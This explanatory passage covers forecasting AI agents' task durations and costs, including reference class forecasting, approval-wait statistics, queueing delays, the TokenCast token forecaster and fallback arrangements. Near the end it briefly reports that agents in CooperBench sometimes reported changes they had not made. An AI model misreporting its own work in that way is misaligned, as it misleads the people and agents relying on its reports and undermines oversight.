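An agent should apply the correction for past errors only to its own work. Suppose it forecasts 90 minutes of work and 180 minutes of waiting, and its log shows that it usually overestimates its own work threefold, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the tests by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko. Correcting only the work estimate gives 30 + 180 = 210 minutes. Dividing the whole forecast by three gives 90 minutes, half the forecast wait.

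In *ACEM*, El-Ramly (2026) proposes estimating cost as the sum of token, human time and infrastructure costs. Rejected work raises both token and human time costs, because the agent has to redo the work and a person has to find and explain the fault. El-Ramly multiplies the token cost by 1 + *r* × *n*, where *r* is the share of outputs that reviewers reject and *n* is the average number of extra attempts per rejection. In the earlier bug fix example, where reviewers return each task 0.43 times on average, the multiplier is 1.43. El-Ramly has not yet tested the model on project data.

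### Reference class forecasting

Estimates of waiting time should come from records, because a model has no experience of how long a particular reviewer takes. Reference class forecasting uses such records to take the outside view. As Flyvbjerg (2006) describes it in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, the forecaster finds a class of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution.

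Flyvbjerg retells a story from Daniel Kahneman, whose team was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated it would take 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had not used it in the first estimate. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

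Britain's transport ministry adopted the method in 2004. Of 172 finished road projects, 80% went over budget by 32% or less. A planner who accepts a 20% risk of overspending on a new road therefore adds 32% to the estimated cost, while one who accepts a 50% risk adds 15%. Flyvbjerg's paper was published before these adjusted budgets could be compared with final costs, so its evidence that the method improves accuracy comes from psychology experiments.

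Some AI agents already have instructions to work this way. *AlphaBet* (2026), which concerns agents that forecast events, includes a prompt for the agent to set a base rate from the reference class before it considers the specifics. This is meant to keep a "vivid but unrepresentative story" from dominating the forecast.

Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Nachuma and Zibran found that GitHub projects merged 71.5% of agents' pull requests overall, but 82.6% of Codex's, 53.8% of Devin's and 43.0% of Copilot's. Any of these three agents would misjudge its chances if it used the overall rate. An agent can also misjudge how long a merge will take if it uses records of human work, since Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to merge than people's in every month they studied. The best class is usually recent requests from the same agent in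 the same project, if there are enough of them.

### What ten approval waits can support

Suppose the ten approvals logged in an agent's project took 5, 8, 12, 20, 35, 60, 90, 180, 600 and 1,440 minutes. The median is 47.5 minutes and the mean is 245. The two longest waits make up 83% of the total.

Ten records support only rough conclusions, even if the waits are independent and reviewers' habits have not changed. The true median could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 600 minutes (a 98% confidence interval). The mean depends heavily on the longest wait, and would be 112 minutes without it.

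High limits are especially uncertain. The chance that the next wait will be longer than all ten recorded waits is 1 in 11, or 9%, so the agent can use the longest, 1,440 minutes, as a rough 90% limit. For a 95% limit, it would need at least 19 records.

The log may also leave out requests that nobody has answered yet, which makes waits look too short. In Nachuma and Zibran's data, 6.9% of pull requests were still open when data collection ended.

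### How the parts combine

You can add the mean times of consecutive steps to get the mean total, but you can't do the same with medians. If a change needs two approvals, one after the other, and each is like those in the log, the mean total is 490 minutes. Adding the two medians gives 95 minutes, but if the waits are independent, the median total is 185 minutes, because either approval may be slow.

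When an agent needs two answers and requests them at the same time, it has to wait for the later one. Suppose two reviewers respond independently, and each one's response time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 minutes. The first answer arrives after 30 minutes on average, because it can come from either reviewer. The other reviewer then takes another 60 minutes on average, because with an exponential distribution the expected remaining wait is the same however long the agent has already waited. Getting both answers therefore takes 90 minutes on average, or 1.5 times the mean for one. The log has more very long waits than an exponential distribution would, so two parallel approvals like those in the log take 426 minutes on average, or 1.74 times the mean for one.

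Chances of success multiply if the outcomes are independent, so three approvals with a 90% chance each have a 73% chance (0.9³) of all being granted. But delays and refusals can share a cause, and the table shows how much this affects the estimate.

| Parts | Independent | Always the same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two waits from the log, one after another (mean) | 490 min | 490 min |
| Two waits from the log, at the same time (mean) | 426 min | 245 min |
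| Three approvals with a 90% chance each | 73% | 90% |

To estimate a whole task, a short program can add up the steps thousands of times, drawing the waits at random from the log each time. In the earlier bug fix example, drawing the approval waits from the log instead of assuming 180 minutes every time gives a mean total of 401 minutes and a median of 130. The agent has to allow 640 minutes for an 80% chance of finishing in time.

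### When the reviewer gets busier

A log becomes misleading when the reviewer's workload changes. In the simplest queue model, requests arrive at random and one reviewer handles them in order, with review times that follow an exponential distribution. If the reviewer can handle *μ* requests an hour and *λ* arrive, the average time from submission to answer is

1 / (*μ* − *λ*) hours.

A reviewer who can handle 6 requests an hour takes an average of 30 minutes to answer each one, including time in the queue, when 4 arrive per hour, and 120 minutes when 5.5 arrive. A 38% increase in workload therefore quadruples the time to an answer. If 6 or more arrive every hour, the queue keeps growing.

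Returned work joins the same queue. If agents submit 4 new changes an hour and 30% of all submissions come back, the reviewer receives 4/0.7, or 5.7, submissions an hour. Each submission then waits an average of three and a half hours for an answer. Agents can therefore shorten the wait for everyone by testing their changes better before submitting them.

An agent can also cause the delay itself. If it starts five subagents and each one submits a change, it should expect some of the changes to wait longer than usual. The model's exact figures are unreliable because they are based on a reviewer who never takes a break and a workload that has been steady for a long time. But a harness can still count the open requests and warn the agent when there are more than usual.

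### Revising the forecast during the task

Suppose 60 minutes have passed without an answer. Only four waits in the log lasted longer than that, and they continued for another 30, 120, 540 and 1,380 minutes. The mean remaining wait is therefore 517.5 minutes. An agent that subtracts the hour from its original forecast of 245 minutes will expect only 185 more.

Four records are very few, and without the longest wait, the mean remaining wait would be 230 minutes. But the original forecast would then have been 112 minutes, so the expected wait would still have roughly doubled. If the agent gets more specific news, such as a message from the reviewer promising an answer at three o'clock, it should use that instead of the log.

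It is less clear how silence should change the chance of approval. Nachuma and Zibran found that pull requests with at least one review were much more likely to merge. But among reviewed pull requests, those that waited longer for their first review were more likely to merge, probably because of how projects set priorities.

A harness can revise a forecast of token use without querying the model. *TokenCast*, published in September 2026, does this with small statistical models trained on recorded runs. It describes each stretch of a run by the number of model calls (*n*), the growth of the history (*g*), and the leftover token use (*b*). If the history is *L* tokens long when the stretch begins, the stretch uses *nL* + *b* tokens.

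When stretch B follows stretch A, every call in B also reads what A added to the history, which adds *n*(B) × *g*(A) tokens to the total. For example, a test report that adds 5,000 tokens to the history with 30 calls left raises the total by 150,000 tokens. *TokenCast* predicts such effects and updates its forecast after each call, which takes about 33 milliseconds of computation over a whole run.

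Its data cover 11,712 runs of 240 tasks with six models. The table shows the average error in tokens for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench tasks. The first column gives the error for forecasts of the whole run, and the second gives the error for forecasts of the rest of the run.

| Method | Before the task | After each call |
|---|---|---|
| Median of past runs | 179,000 | 130,000 |
| Asking the model | 152,000 | 126,000 |
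| *TokenCast* | 144,000 | 80,000 |

These runs used 476,000 tokens on average, and even the best forecast before the task was off by 30% of that. Across all models and benchmarks, *TokenCast*'s error before the task was on average 2.2% higher than that of the best of four rival methods. After each call, its error was 27.8% lower than the best rival's, so its advantage comes from observing the run. Three of the rivals were designed to predict the length of a single response, so the comparison with asking the model is more informative.

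*TokenCast*'s ranges were also better calibrated. The 90% ranges it gave before the task contained the true cost 82% of the time, compared with 53% for the model's own ranges, which were less than half as wide. For ranges given after each call, the figures were 91% and 77%.

In one software repair, the first forecast was 195,000 tokens. It rose to 282,000 after an attempt to reproduce the bug failed, then fell to 252,000 once the agent found a workaround. The run used 243,000 tokens.

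The method needs records from similar work. On an unfamiliar kind of task, its forecasts of the remaining cost had errors 47% larger than those from asking the model, but 9% smaller once it had ten tasks of that kind to learn from. When a version trained in one harness was used in another, its forecasts were barely better than the median of past runs.

*TokenCast* has not been shown to forecast the parts of a task that depend on other people or agents. It predicts tokens, not time, and half of its runs used a harness with both approval prompts and subagents switched off. A harness could learn to predict waiting times from its logs in a similar way, but this would need testing.

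### A single figure or a range

As with pinball loss, the best single estimate depends on how bad it is to be late compared with early. If each minute late is four times as bad as each minute early, the agent should give the time it has an 80% chance of meeting. In the bug fix example, that is 640 minutes, almost five times the median.

For a total over many tasks, the agent should use the mean, because a few long approval waits far outweigh the time saved on short ones. Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% level for an investor with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others, but this advice does not suit approval waits.

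A range is better when someone has to plan around the result. A developer who is told "Probably about two hours, but there is a one in five chance of more than ten and a half" knows not to promise the fix for this afternoon. The agent doing the work should not see the upper figure, because it may use all the time allowed. Flyvbjerg reports the same worry about construction budgets, that people spend reserves because the money is available.

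### Asking early and agreeing on a fallback

An agent can shorten a wait by asking before it needs the answer. If it has 30 minutes of work that doesn't depend on an approval, requesting the approval before starting that work saves up to 30 minutes, or 22.5 on average with the waits in the log. The agent can also find out before writing any code that a reviewer rejects the design. But it may interrupt someone with a question it could have answered itself, and Wang and colleagues weigh that interruption against the delay in their model.

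A fallback can help more than a better forecast. Suppose the agent and its developer agree that a second reviewer, who is always available, will decide at once if the first has not answered within three hours. The mean wait falls from 245 minutes to 77, and the longest possible wait falls from a day to three hours. The second reviewer decides only two of the ten requests.

When another agent promises to deliver something, an agent can check the work instead of trusting the promise. Agents in CooperBench sometimes reported changes they had not made. Suppose a partner keeps 90% of its promises, and a broken one takes 40 minutes to repair if the agent discovers it at the end but 10 if it discovers it at once. An early check saves an average of 0.1 × 30, or 3 minutes, so it is worthwhile if it takes less time than that. If the partner keeps only 60% of its promises, the check can take up to 12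 minutes. The partner should therefore promise something that a program can check quickly, such as a function with a given name that passes a given test by three o'clock.

### When the statistics should overrule the agent

An agent's own forecast can be more accurate than a simple statistical one. In *TokenCast*'s data, all six models made forecasts before SWE-bench tasks with errors 12% to 22% smaller than those from using the median of past runs. A harness should therefore record both forecasts, compare them with the results, and use whichever has been more accurate. It should do this separately for each part of the task, since an agent may forecast its own work well and a reviewer's delays badly.

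The agent may know something the records do not contain, such as an out-of-office notice. It should then be able to depart from the statistical forecast, but only if it states a reason. The harness should log that reason so the developer can check whether such exceptions improve the forecasts. Flyvbjerg sets a similar condition for project managers, who may use a smaller margin only if they have evidence that they estimate better than their colleagues did.

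Combining forecasts can be more accurate than choosing one. *TokenCast* predicts a run's cost both as a whole and by adding up its parts. With GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench, the whole-run forecast was more accurate before the task, and the sum of the parts was more accurate during it. Their average was more accurate than either one at both points.

Comparing an estimate with how long past tasks like it took can reveal a missing dependency. If the parts add up to two hours but the last twenty similar fixes each took a day, the agent has probably left out someone the task depends on.
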